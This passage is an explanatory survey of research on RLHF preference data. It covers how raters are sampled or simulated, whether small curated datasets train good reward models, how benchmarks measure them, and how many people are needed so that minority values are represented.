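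Developers can also influence preferences deliberately. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested ways of training people and designing the interface so that their choices better fitted the mathematical model the researchers planned to use. The experiments involved sequences of actions rather than chatbot answers. These methods make the data easier to fit, but a good fit is then weaker evidence that the model describes how people naturally choose.

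### What people ask for in their own words

An open question doesn't force people to choose between two answers. Before talking to any models, PRISM's 1,500 participants described how an AI model should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted these descriptions, which averaged about 40 words, by the values they mentioned.

Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached a quarter. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the model to stick to facts, some wanted it to present every side, and others wanted expert sources or peer-reviewed science. A few wanted it to state unpopular truths without regard for political correctness. Two people who both prefer the more truthful answer could therefore choose different answers when expert consensus conflicts with an unpopular opinion.

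Some requests directly conflicted. Of the 15% who mentioned how human a model should seem, 57% wanted it to be more human and 33% did not. Of the 11% who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, sometimes calling them censorship. Many people also made conditional requests, such as that a model avoid abusive language unless the user wants it. Comparisons can capture such a rule only if the dataset includes both prompts where the user asks for abusive language and prompts where the user doesn't.

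These percentages are approximate. Two people who independently coded a tenth of the descriptions agreed only moderately (kappa 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). The descriptions also show what came to mind, so someone who did not mention honesty may still care about it. The question suggested that a model might behave differently in professional work and storytelling, which probably encouraged some of the conditional answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that models' persistent factual errors suggest current training fails to identify what people want. But a model can also make errors because it doesn't know the answer, even if its developers understand that people want accuracy.

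### From survey answers to simulated comparisons

Careful questioning is expensive, so some researchers use language models to get more out of the answers they already have. PLURAL does this with 100 respondents per country from the Integrated Values Survey. Agarwal and colleagues divided the population into 24 groups by sex, age and education and sampled each in proportion to its size, which gives an average of about four people per group.

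The researchers arranged the survey into 59 groups of related questions and kept the 41 that concern how people ought to live or act. They left out questions about personal habits, such as how often someone attends religious services, and about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair. For each person and group of questions, a language model used the person's answers and demographic details to write five prompts with paired replies. A second step expanded the replies to the length of normal chatbot answers.

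Starting from real survey answers appears to help. For India, Agarwal and colleagues also generated the same amount of data from invented personas. Training on the survey-based data reduced a model's error against the country's cultural profile by 18.1%, while training on the persona data reduced it by 7.0%.

PLURAL contains about 250 comparisons per person, but all of them come from the same set of survey answers, so for estimating how opinion divides within a country, the dataset still has only 100 people. That gives a margin of error of about ten points on an evenly divided question. Training also removed some of the differences between countries. Models trained separately on each country's data with direct preference optimisation retained only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles. Models trained simply to imitate the preferred replies retained 30%, so the training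 method accounts for part of the loss.

### The respondent coverage gap

Other researchers simulate the respondents. They give a language model a demographic description, such as a woman in her thirties living in the United States, and have it complete a survey as that person. They usually check the results one question at a time, comparing the shares of simulated and real people who gave each answer.

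A simulation can pass this check even if almost none of its simulated people are realistic. Suppose half a population answers yes to ten related questions and the other half answers no to all ten. If a simulation decides each answer by a separate coin flip, it will match the 50% figure on every question, but only about one simulated person in 500 will give the same set of answers as a real person.

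Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure of this failure. They treat a person's answers to 100 questions as a point and find the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, so that the measure reflects people who are poorly matched but ignores the most extreme cases. Then they divide by the same figure for real people:

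respondent coverage gap = distance from real people to the nearest simulated person / distance from real people to the nearest other real person

A value of 1 means that the simulation covers the population as well as another sample of real people would. The researchers tested six language models on American respondents to the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies, usually comparing 100 real people with 100 simulated people who had the same demographic traits. They also tried simple statistical methods. One draws each answer independently from the real distribution for that question. Another, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions.

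| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws for each question | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, adjusted to match each question's real distribution | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six language models did worse than independent draws, which ignore every connection between a person's answers. This comparison favors the statistical methods, because the researchers fitted those methods to the same real people used in the test. Once the researchers adjusted the language models to match the real distribution for each question, the models did slightly better than independent draws. So the models do capture something about which opinions go together, though less than a table of correlations does.

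Some models produced people who were too typical and left out unusual ones, while others, on the election survey, produced combinations of answers far from those of any real person. Stronger models, more reasoning and a fuller record of the simulated person's earlier answers usually narrowed the gap, and in a few cases brought it below that of independent draws, but no setting matched the copula. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at that scale still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey.

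Combinations of answers matter for preference data because they show whether the same people are in the minority on issue after issue. Simulated respondents who match only the percentage of people who gave each answer cannot show this.

More information about each person has limited benefit. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave language models the backgrounds and past answers of members of a Dutch panel and had them predict the same people's later answers. On the panel's regular surveys, GPT-5.4 was right 53% of the time with this information and 48% without it. Predictions were best for questions on which most people agree and for people with common patterns of answers, and worst for subjective questions and unusual people. The models also almost entirely failed to recover the groups of like-minded respondents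 found in the real answers. This method therefore gives a developer with a small sample the least help with unusual people, whom the sample is most likely to lack.

PLURAL may do better, because its models worked from each person's answers about the values in question. Agarwal and colleagues found that people within a country differed about as much in the generated data as in the survey. This shows that the data have a realistic amount of variety, but not that they contain the right people. The respondent coverage gap would be a stricter check.

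### Using predictions without replacing people

Predictions can still be useful if human answers correct them. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested a method called prediction-powered inference. It combines a survey with a much larger file that records people's demographic traits but not their opinions. A model predicts everyone's answer, and then

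estimate = average prediction in the large file + average of (real answer − predicted answer) in the survey

Suppose a model predicts that 60% of a population would choose answer A, and that 62% of a rater sample would. Only 54% of the raters actually choose A, so the model's prediction for them is eight points too high. Subtracting eight points from the population prediction gives a corrected estimate of 52%. This is lower than the raters' own 54% because the model predicts slightly less support for A in the population than among the raters.

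The correction works even if the model is badly biased, because the bias can be estimated from the human answers. As with stratification, the gain in precision depends on how much of the variation in opinion the model can predict. If the large file is big enough, a model that predicts 10% of the variance makes an estimate from 500 raters as precise as one from about 556 raters without the model, and a model that predicts 40% makes it as precise as one from about 833.

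In practice, Wei and Zhu found gains near the lower end of that range. They estimated averages for 83 questions from two American surveys, using census data on over three million people as the large file. Models trained on earlier waves of the same surveys increased the effective sample size by about 12% for health questions and 7.5% for opinions. The best language models increased it by less than 3% for either. Language models were more competitive on new questions with little training data. For one question about people's own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions were about as good as those of a conventional model trained on 1,000 answers.

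A developer could use the same method by having a language model predict people's choices on 10,000 prompts, then correcting the average with raters' judgments on a random 500 of them. This would improve an estimate of, for example, how often people prefer the more cautious answer. It would not show how a particular group or person would choose unless the raters included enough such people to correct the predictions for them separately.

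The method also assumes that the human sample and the large file of predictions represent the same population. If the raters are volunteers whose values differ from those of other people with the same traits, the correction will move the estimate towards the volunteers' values, and adding more predictions will not fix that.

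## Evidence that small curated sets train good reward models

Reward models trained on small datasets often do well in tests, which gives developers a practical reason to trust such datasets. The idea that a small dataset can be enough became popular in 2023 with "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment". LIMA fine-tuned a large language model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without any preference comparisons, and people often liked the results as much as those of models trained on far more data.

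HelpSteer2, a dataset of roughly 10,000 pairs, brought the idea to reward models in 2024. Nvidia used it to train a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scored 93.9% on RewardBench, then the standard test. The score is the share of test pairs in which the reward model ranks the known better answer higher. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists 95.1% as the best score among earlier open models.

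Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on growing portions of four datasets. On RewardBench, 10,000 examples or a tenth of a dataset was often enough, and adding more sometimes lowered the score. For instance, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, outperformed 140,000 from HH. More data did help when the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs. In that setting, each doubling of the SafeRLHF data added 2.4 to 4.7 points on average.

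Developers have since included small sets in larger ones. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia trained a reward model on 82,000 pairs, including those from HelpSteer2. Its researchers credit this stage of training with making the model's answers less wordy and repetitive, which nearly everyone would want.

### Getting more from existing labels

Some methods keep only part of a large labelled dataset. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) take an implicit score for each answer from a model already trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen one's and keep the pairs with the smallest gaps.

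The rule is based on the training loss, in which a pair's influence on the model is proportional to 1 / (1 + exp(gap)). This is 0.5 for a gap of 0 and only 0.02 for a gap of 4, so pairs that a model already ranks confidently change it little. Qi and colleagues tested the rule on four datasets, training both reward models and language models. The rule outperformed five other selection methods, and the selected 10% of the data beat the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases. The best share to keep was 10–15%. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) similarly reports that performance rises as the selection grows, then levels off or declines.

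These results show that much preference data is redundant for training. But the gap can't be calculated until someone has said which answer is better, so the method saves computing time but doesn't reduce the number of human judgments needed.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from each pair. They sort comparisons by how strongly people seem to prefer the winner, then train the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score gaps. They tested three signs of strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers to 5,323 prompts, with four judgments per pair. Agreement among the four raters worked best. Using it raised the score on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, by 3.0 points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training, and matched that training with about 30% fewer pairs. Raters' own statements that a preference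 was clear or slight added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response times did not help, perhaps because raters also had to explain their choices.

The 30% saving is in pairs, each of which needs four judgments. With a budget of 2,800 judgments, a developer could collect four on each of 700 pairs or one on each of 2,800 pairs, and Kaufmann and colleagues did not compare these options. Their result is still encouraging for representing a population, because agreement among four people is a rough measure of how opinion divides. A pair that splits raters three to one should have a smaller score gap than a pair on which all four agree, and the method trains the model to reflect this difference.

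In *GFRIEND*, Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) trained a model to write out its reasoning before choosing an answer, using 3,000 pairs from a dataset of 80,000. The model produced several judgments for each pair, and the researchers taught it to favour those that matched the recorded choice. Matching each correct judgment with each incorrect one can turn a single label into several training pairs, so two correct and three incorrect judgments give six. The resulting model scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 61.2% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same 3,000 pairs.

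That comparison overstates the new method's advantage. The Bradley–Terry model scored 46.7% and 44.2% on two other tests, where guessing would give about 50%, so something probably went wrong in its training. In a separate study, described below, an ordinary reward model of similar size trained on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs averaged 89% across RewardBench's four sections, though it started from a different language model. These results support the use of small datasets more strongly than they support the new method.

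### How active selection chooses a pair

Active learning can save judgments because it chooses what to label before anyone labels it. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, built a system that works through a list of prompts in batches and repeats five steps:

1. Thirty language models each answer every prompt in the batch.
2. A reward model predicts a score for each answer and estimates how uncertain the prediction is.
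3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 answers to each prompt.
4. A judge says which of the two is better.
5. The researchers retrain the reward model on all the comparisons so far, which improves its predictions for the next batch.

Several small networks score each answer. The predicted score is the average of their scores, and the uncertainty is the standard deviation. One of the selection rules, DeltaUCB, adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted score to get the highest plausible score and subtracts it to get the lowest. In this invented example with four answers, the multiple is 1.

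| Answer | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Lowest plausible | Highest plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| C | −0.3 | 0.7 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

DeltaUCB picks the pair of answers with the largest plausible gap, which is the highest plausible score of one answer minus the lowest plausible score of the other. For B and C the gap is 1.4 − (−1.0) = 2.4, so B could have up to a 92% chance of winning. A and D have the highest and lowest predictions, but their largest plausible gap is only 1.9. The judge therefore compares B with C. The rule favours pairs that probably differ in quality and from which the reward model can still learn.

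A second rule, DRTS, draws a random plausible score for each answer and selects the answer with the highest score, then draws new scores and selects the answer with the lowest. The table compares these rules with others after training on the full set of about 60,000 prompts. Gains are in percentage points over the untrained model, and a difference of less than two points in the last column could be due to chance.

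| How the pair is chosen | Gain for a language model, average of four tests | Gain for a reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The two answers with the most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| One answer each from a large and a small model of the same family | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The largest data savings were in training language models directly. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset without active selection, and random selection also worked well for them. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that reward models benefit more from variety than from large differences in quality.

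In these experiments, a language model scored answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. This is a reasonable and cheap way to compare selection rules, but it means there was no population of raters whose views the data could represent. With human raters, a rule that favors large quality gaps between answers would probably select fewer contested items, where both answers can be good.

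The two lines of work also give nearly opposite advice. Qi and colleagues keep pairs with small gaps, while Melikidze and colleagues look for large ones and warn that a model learns little from comparing two strong answers. Shen and colleagues instead chose pairs whose answers differ most in content, and found little benefit over random choice for models with a billion or more parameters. How informative a comparison is evidently depends on the stage of selection and the kind of model, so a developer should test any selection rule against a random selection of the same size.

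### What curated data add at large scale

Skywork-Reward-V2 is the strongest evidence that more data still helps. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs from over 40 public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs, and language models labelled others using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs, tested it on the human-checked ones, and searched the pool for more pairs like those it got wrong. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. In the second stage, language models and the first-stage reward models filtered the remaining millions without human help.

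The table compares the 8-billion-parameter version with two earlier models. PPE Preference measures agreement with the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors. The last column is the average of seven benchmarks.

| Reward model | Training pairs | RewardBench | PPE Preference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's 70B model, HelpSteer2 | about 10,000 | 93.9% | 64.2% | 71.6% |
| Earlier Skywork 8B model | about 80,000 | 93.1% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
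| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 26 million | 96.4% | 77.3% | 85.8% |

On RewardBench, the HelpSteer2 reward model, trained on 10,000 preference pairs, scores nearly as well as one trained on 26 million. Across all seven benchmarks, it trails by 14 points despite being almost nine times as large. Several "less is more" results from 2024 relied on RewardBench, which could no longer distinguish good reward models from better ones. Liu and colleagues found that improvements on RewardBench from about 80% to above 90% did not consistently carry over to other benchmarks.

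Their ablations, which removed parts of the process to see what each contributed, support curation over quantity. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding curated pairs kept raising the score. A model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of that version, beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average.

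What people did during curation mattered a great deal. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, and filtering by people added 2.3. A further test compared three ways of working, starting from an average score of 71.0:

| What annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a full checking procedure | 74.2 |

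The first row is the usual task in preference data, and its 0.4-point gain is smaller than the 0.6-point difference between equivalent batches. Nearly all the benefit came from guidelines and checking. This is good evidence that curation removes mistakes, but little evidence about whether 26 million pairs represent anyone's values better than 10,000 do.

Some of the curation could make the data less representative. Liu and colleagues discarded 14 million pairs that failed their checks, then reversed the labels and added the pairs to the training data for an experimental model, which raised the average score from 85.8% to 88.6%. Reversing a label corrects an error if the original marked a wrong calculation as better, but if the original recorded someone's preference for a religious answer, it replaces that person's view with the opposite one. The second stage also kept pairs partly because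 they matched a reward model's predictions, which works like an agreement filter.

### Why subjective measures stopped improving

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, studied the effect of scale without this kind of curation. They took about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets as the amount of training data increased.

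On adversarial tests, which contain well-written answers with deliberate flaws, the loss fell steadily for models of every size. On objective tests, such as mathematics and coding, the largest model improved throughout, while the smallest did not improve. On the three subjective tests, which used choices by Chatbot Arena visitors, HelpSteer2's trained raters and GPT-4 respectively, the loss soon levelled off or rose.

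A rising loss could reflect overconfidence. If 65% of people prefer A to B, a reward model with the correct score gap of 0.62 has an average loss of 0.65, while one with a gap of 2 has a loss of 0.83, although both rank A first. Wang and colleagues also rescaled the scores to fit each test set, which removes this kind of error. The subjective results still did not improve with more data, so overconfidence may explain the rise but not the plateau.

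Wang and colleagues suspected that style explained the flat results. As training went on, their models relied less on length and formatting, but many judges like long, heavily formatted answers. Adjusting for style changed the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 results considerably. On the Chatbot Arena test, the largest model then did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, so style had been hiding a benefit of larger models. But more training data still did not help. The adjustment barely changed the HelpSteer2 results, which were also flat, so style cannot be the whole explanation. They leave the question open.

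Another possibility is that the models had reached the limit set by disagreement among raters. If every item splits 65–35, no model can predict more than 65% of individual choices. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that most disagreement in preference data is not random error. But Skywork-Reward-V2 later reached 77% on the Chatbot Arena choices, compared with 63–69% for the models in the WorldPM study. Although the two teams scored the test differently, a gap this large suggests that the plateau was well below the limit. HelpSteer2 also used several raters and checked for consensus, which should have reduced disagreement in that test.

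The most plausible remaining explanation is that the training and test preferences come from different populations. People who vote on Stack Exchange reward correct, concise answers to technical questions, and visitors to a chatbot site may want something different. More Stack Exchange votes would then make the model better at predicting Stack Exchange voters, just as a larger sample from a biased frame makes an estimate more precise but no less biased. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the two sets of preferences conflict. Researchers could test this by training on increasing numbers of choices from the population that supplied the test data and seeing whether the plateau disappears.

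Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary reward models, without the Stack Exchange data, on three datasets of very different sizes. The scores below are adjusted for style.

| Training data | Pairs | Chatbot Arena choices, 7B | Chatbot Arena choices, 72B | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | about 7,000 | 63.3% | 64.8% | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | about 100,000 | 63.2% | 65.1% | 71.8% | 72.8% |
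| RLHFlow | about 800,000 | 66.2% | 68.1% | 79.0% | 79.4% |

Models trained on the 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs predicted visitors' choices about as well as models trained on 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and came within about three points of those trained on 800,000 RLHFlow pairs. These datasets also differ in quality and in who labelled them, so the table does not isolate the effect of size. Training on Stack Exchange before HelpSteer2 raised the scores on visitors' choices to 64.9% and 66.7%. The models apparently learned something useful about answers in general from the forum votes, and training on the small set then adjusted them towards what chatbot users like.

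### What the benchmarks measure

Most of these studies judge success by benchmarks, and RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most common. It has 1,865 items, and about 70% of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. In five of the six domains, each item has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

| Domain | Items | What makes an answer right |
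|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models independently judge it accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program confirms that it obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | It matches the majority of model answers, and a person has checked it |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as a written rubric requires |
| Focus | 495 | It responds to the actual prompt, while the others respond to an altered one |
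| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers, such as any colour of the rainbow |

The researchers wanted items with an agreed right answer. They note that tests based on people's pairwise choices involve subjective preferences, and they made the safety items conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. These choices make sense for measuring competence, but they remove most contested items from the test.

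Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. Scores were much less closely related to training results when the researchers used 17 reward models to train a language model. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% gave similar results, and some high-scoring ones did badly because they were built on a different language model from the one being trained. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, found that top models' scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of training with them.

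A reward model can therefore excel on such a benchmark and still misjudge a population. Suppose two models score answers by

score = 4 × correct + b × secular

where "correct" and "secular" are each 1 or 0. In the population, 55% prefer a secular reply about grief and 45% a religious one. Model X learned b = 0.20, which fits this split. Model Y learned b = 1.39 from a small panel in which 80% preferred the secular reply. On benchmark items, correctness alone decides the ranking, because even Y's preference for secular answers is too weak to outweigh it.

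| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 100% | 100% |
| Predicted share preferring the secular reply | 55% | 80% |
| Individual choices predicted correctly | 55% | 55% |
| Average loss on those choices | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Secular to religious replies after optimisation, τ = 0.1 | 7 to 1 | about 1 million to 1 |

Counting correct predictions cannot distinguish the two models, even in a test on real people's choices, because both always predict the secular reply. PAIR's simulations showed the same weakness in accuracy scores. The average loss does distinguish the models, and only about 110 independent judgments from a random sample of the population would be enough to detect a difference this large four times out of five.

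The Ties domain is the closest to this kind of test, because it penalises large score gaps between equally correct answers. But the right gap on a contested item depends on how the population splits, and is zero only when it splits evenly.

An experiment by Shen and colleagues shows that a reward model's accuracy depends little on the exact split between raters. When they reversed 30% of the labels in each of their four datasets, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. If 90% of raters prefer A, reversing 30% of the labels lowers the recorded share to 66%, which is still a majority. The predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as the researchers reversed more labels.

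### Correcting for selection

Selecting informative comparisons also makes some more likely to be included than others. To find new pairs, Skywork-Reward-V2 retrieved up to eight neighbours of each pair that the reward model got wrong, but only one neighbour of each pair that it got right with 90% confidence. This works well for fixing a model's weaknesses, but the selected pairs no longer have the same mix as the pool.

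Suppose a pool has 8,000 easy pairs, in which people choose the more cautious answer 80% of the time, and 2,000 contested pairs, in which they choose it 45% of the time, for an overall rate of 73%. A selection rule that favours close calls picks 200 easy pairs and 800 contested ones, which lowers the rate to 52%. Weighting each pair by the inverse of its inclusion probability, 40 for easy pairs and 2.5 for contested ones, restores the 73%. But by Kish's formula, the 1,000 weighted pairs are only as precise as about 308 equally weighted ones. A set selected for efficient training can therefore need many more pairs than a random sample to describe a population with the same precision.

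Some selection rules make this correction impossible. For each prompt, DeltaUCB always picks the pair of answers with the largest plausible gap, so no other pair can be selected. DRTS gives other pairs some chance, which a developer could estimate by repeating the random draws many times. A simpler safeguard is to choose a fixed share of the comparisons at random and record which ones.

Training a reward model may not require the weights. If pairs are selected using only their prompts and answers, and the model is flexible enough to fit the true preference on every pair, an unweighted fit still gives the right score gaps. Neyman allowed this exception for learning how one quantity depends on another.

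The exception does not cover rules that use people's choices, such as Qi and colleagues' rule. In 100 similar pairs, for example, 70 raters might choose the secular answer and 30 the religious one, while the selecting model scores the secular answer one point higher. The gap is then +1 for each secular choice and −1 for each religious choice. Because the method ranks negative gaps first, it takes all 30 religious choices before any secular one, and a selection of 30 pairs would suggest that everyone prefers the religious answer. Real datasets are more varied than this, and the method did well on its own tests, but the selected pairs are unsuitable for estimating how opinion divides.

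### Which claims of efficiency survive

Good evidence shows that a few thousand careful comparisons can train a useful reward model, at least for qualities on which people largely agree. Good evidence also shows that checking labels helps more than adding unchecked ones. However, a small set does as well as a large one only when the large set is of poor quality or the benchmark is too easy.

The savings are often smaller than the headline figures suggest. Training on a selected 10% of an already labelled dataset saves computing but not labelling, and active selection saved far more when training language models than when training reward models. None of these experiments held the number of comparisons fixed while varying the number of people who made them, so they don't justify hiring fewer raters.

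None of these studies tested whether a reward model trained on a selected set predicts how a population divides on contested items. A developer could ask a random sample of the target population to judge a few hundred such items, then compare the average loss on those judgments for models trained on the selected set, a random set of the same size and the full dataset.

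## How many people are enough, and what happens to minority values

A random sample of the target population could show whether a reward model predicts how people divide, but the size of that sample depends on what the developer wants to know. To have a 95% chance of finding which of two answers most people prefer, a developer needs roughly

raters = 2.7 × s(1 − s) / (s − 0.5)²

where s is the majority's share. The table assumes that raters are a simple random sample and report their preferences correctly.

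| What the developer wants to know | Random raters needed |
|---|---|
| Which side leads on a 95–5 item | 1 |
| Which side leads on a 60–40 item | about 65 |
| Which side leads on a 52–48 item | about 1,700 |
| Which side leads on every one of 100 items, each split 52–48 | about 6,800 per item |
| Which side leads within a group that makes up 1% of the population, if the group splits 70–30 | about 2,200 |
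| How that group divides, to within ten points | about 9,600 |

The last two figures are large only because a random sample contains so few members of the group. A developer who can recruit directly from the group needs 15 people for the first and 96 for the second. A random panel of 145 has a 23% chance of including no one from such a group. If the population consisted of 100 groups of this size, the panel would miss about 23 of them on average.

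These figures also assume that people's opinions don't affect whether they take part. If 52% of the population favors A and 48% favors B, but A's supporters take part at 90% of the rate of B's, A's recorded share is 49.4%, so B would appear to lead even in an unlimited sample.

### Sampling people and issues together

Most developers could not collect 1,700 judgments on each contested item, so they rely on the reward model to learn from similar items. The total number of judgments therefore matters more than the number per item. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) works out how large that total should be.

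Each observation in Qiu's framework is one randomly chosen person's answer on one randomly chosen issue, with more important issues more likely to be chosen. In a preference dataset, an issue is a prompt with two candidate answers. A policy is a set of answers, one for each issue. Its score is the share of all person–issue pairs in which its answer matches the person's.

About 380 random pairs are enough to estimate this score to within five points for one policy that the developer picked in advance, and about 920 are enough for 21 policies at once. But developers usually search for the policy that fits the sample best, and with enough policies to choose from, one will fit well by luck.

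Qiu measures the range of available policies by their Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of issues on which the policies can produce every possible combination of answers. The earlier reward model, which scores answers by a × length + b × politeness, has a VC dimension of 2. If one pair of answers differs only in length and another only in politeness, changing the signs of a and b produces all four combinations of choices. Three pairs have eight combinations, but the model can produce at most six, whichever pairs the developer uses.

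Let V be the VC dimension. With probability at least 1 − δ, every available policy's score in the sample is within ε of its score in the population if

number of pairs ≥ (c / ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

where c is a constant. The policy that fits the sample best then scores within 2ε of the best policy available, because the sample can overrate the first by at most ε and underrate the second by at most ε.

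The formula does not include the population's size, which supports using small datasets. But the result assumes that people are drawn independently and at random from the whole population, and issues from all those that matter. Real datasets break this assumption when raters volunteer, when one person makes 40 comparisons, or when all the prompts come from one website. With volunteers, the bound describes how well a policy represents the kind of people who volunteer.

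The formula also gives no practical number, because Qiu's proof does not specify c. With c = 1, and ε and δ both 0.05, the model with two features needs about 5,300 pairs. If a reward model with 8 billion parameters had a VC dimension of 8 billion, it would need about 90 trillion pairs. Developers train useful reward models of that size on 10,000 pairs, so the condition is sufficient but far from necessary. The formula covers the worst case, in which training could produce any policy the network can express. In practice, a language model's earlier training makes some policies much more likely than others.

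A policy can also score well while ignoring a small group. A group that makes up 1% of the population can change a policy's score by at most one percentage point, so with ε = 0.05 a policy that goes against that group on every issue could look as good as any other. The score also doesn't measure whether the same people lose every time.

### Does global representation need millions of judgments?

In the position paper *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) put the figure far higher, estimating that it takes 10 million to 100 million samples to represent the world. They say developers usually collect 1,000 to 10,000. Several public datasets already have more than 10,000. The paper also argues that no RLHF system can represent diverse values, resist manipulation and remain practical to train all at once.

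Their definition of representativeness does not require ten million people. They call a model representative if the estimate of how much people value it, on average, is within ε of the true average. On a scale from 0 to 1, a random sample of about 9,600 people achieves an ε of 0.01, whether the population is one country or the whole world. Estimating the average this precisely in each of 1,000 groups would take about ten million people.

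Sahoo and colleagues also say that the required sample grows in proportion to the population, which is true of a census but not of a sample. They claim that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe a model's context. This claim assumes that the model must perform well under every possible disturbance, and they support it with an outline instead of a full proof. They acknowledge that such worst-case reasoning may overstate how much computation is needed in particular settings and that they have not tested it on real systems. The paper does not establish a minimum number of people, though broader data may well be harder to protect from manipulation.

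### Panels that choose a model for everyone

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to study how the choice of raters affects people who are not among them. Ideally, they would have trained a language model on the feedback from each panel of raters. They approximated this without training new models by letting panels choose among the 21 existing models in the dataset.

Each panel came from either the US sample or the UK sample, which had roughly 300 people each. Four kinds of panel contained 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn at random. Three other kinds contained 100 people drawn only from men, only from White people or only from people aged 45 and over. Each panel chose the model whose answers to opening prompts had the highest average rating.

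Over many random draws, the researchers recorded how well the chosen models suited everyone in the national sample, people who were not men, people who were not White and people under 45. They measured each group's welfare by its average rating of the model and by how often members who saw the model rated it highest among the four or fewer they saw.

Smaller panels more often chose a model that people liked less, and panels of men did worse for the US population than mixed panels of the same size. The choices of all-White panels appeared to suit the US population as a whole better than those of representative panels, but they suited non-White people worse.

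An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 80% of a population is White.

| Model | Average rating, White people | Average rating, everyone else | Average rating, population |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 50 | 66.0 |
| Y | 67 | 58 | 65.2 |

White raters prefer X by three points, so a White panel picks it fairly reliably. Across all raters X leads by less than one point, so a representative panel often picks Y by chance. The White panel therefore does slightly better on the overall average, but each time it picks X where a representative panel would have picked Y, non-White raters lose eight points.

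No model suited most people. Even the most popular one in the US was its users' first choice only 45% of the time, and they compared it with at most three others. If they had compared it with all 20 others, that share could only have been lower.

The results were similar in the UK, and also when the researchers estimated how participants would have rated models they never saw. Kirk and colleagues warn that the samples are too small to be representative on traits the researchers did not match to the population. Groups may also have favoured different models because they talked about different subjects. Since the panels chose among finished models, the experiment cannot show how much a panel's values would affect a model trained on its choices.

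### How pooled comparisons rank answers

Combining people's comparisons into one reward model score involves a similar choice on behalf of everyone. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effect of this when people disagree. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is.

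They proved that, under the same conditions as in the Paris example, pooling the preferences of people who disagree ranks answers by their average win rate. This voting rule is called the Borda count.

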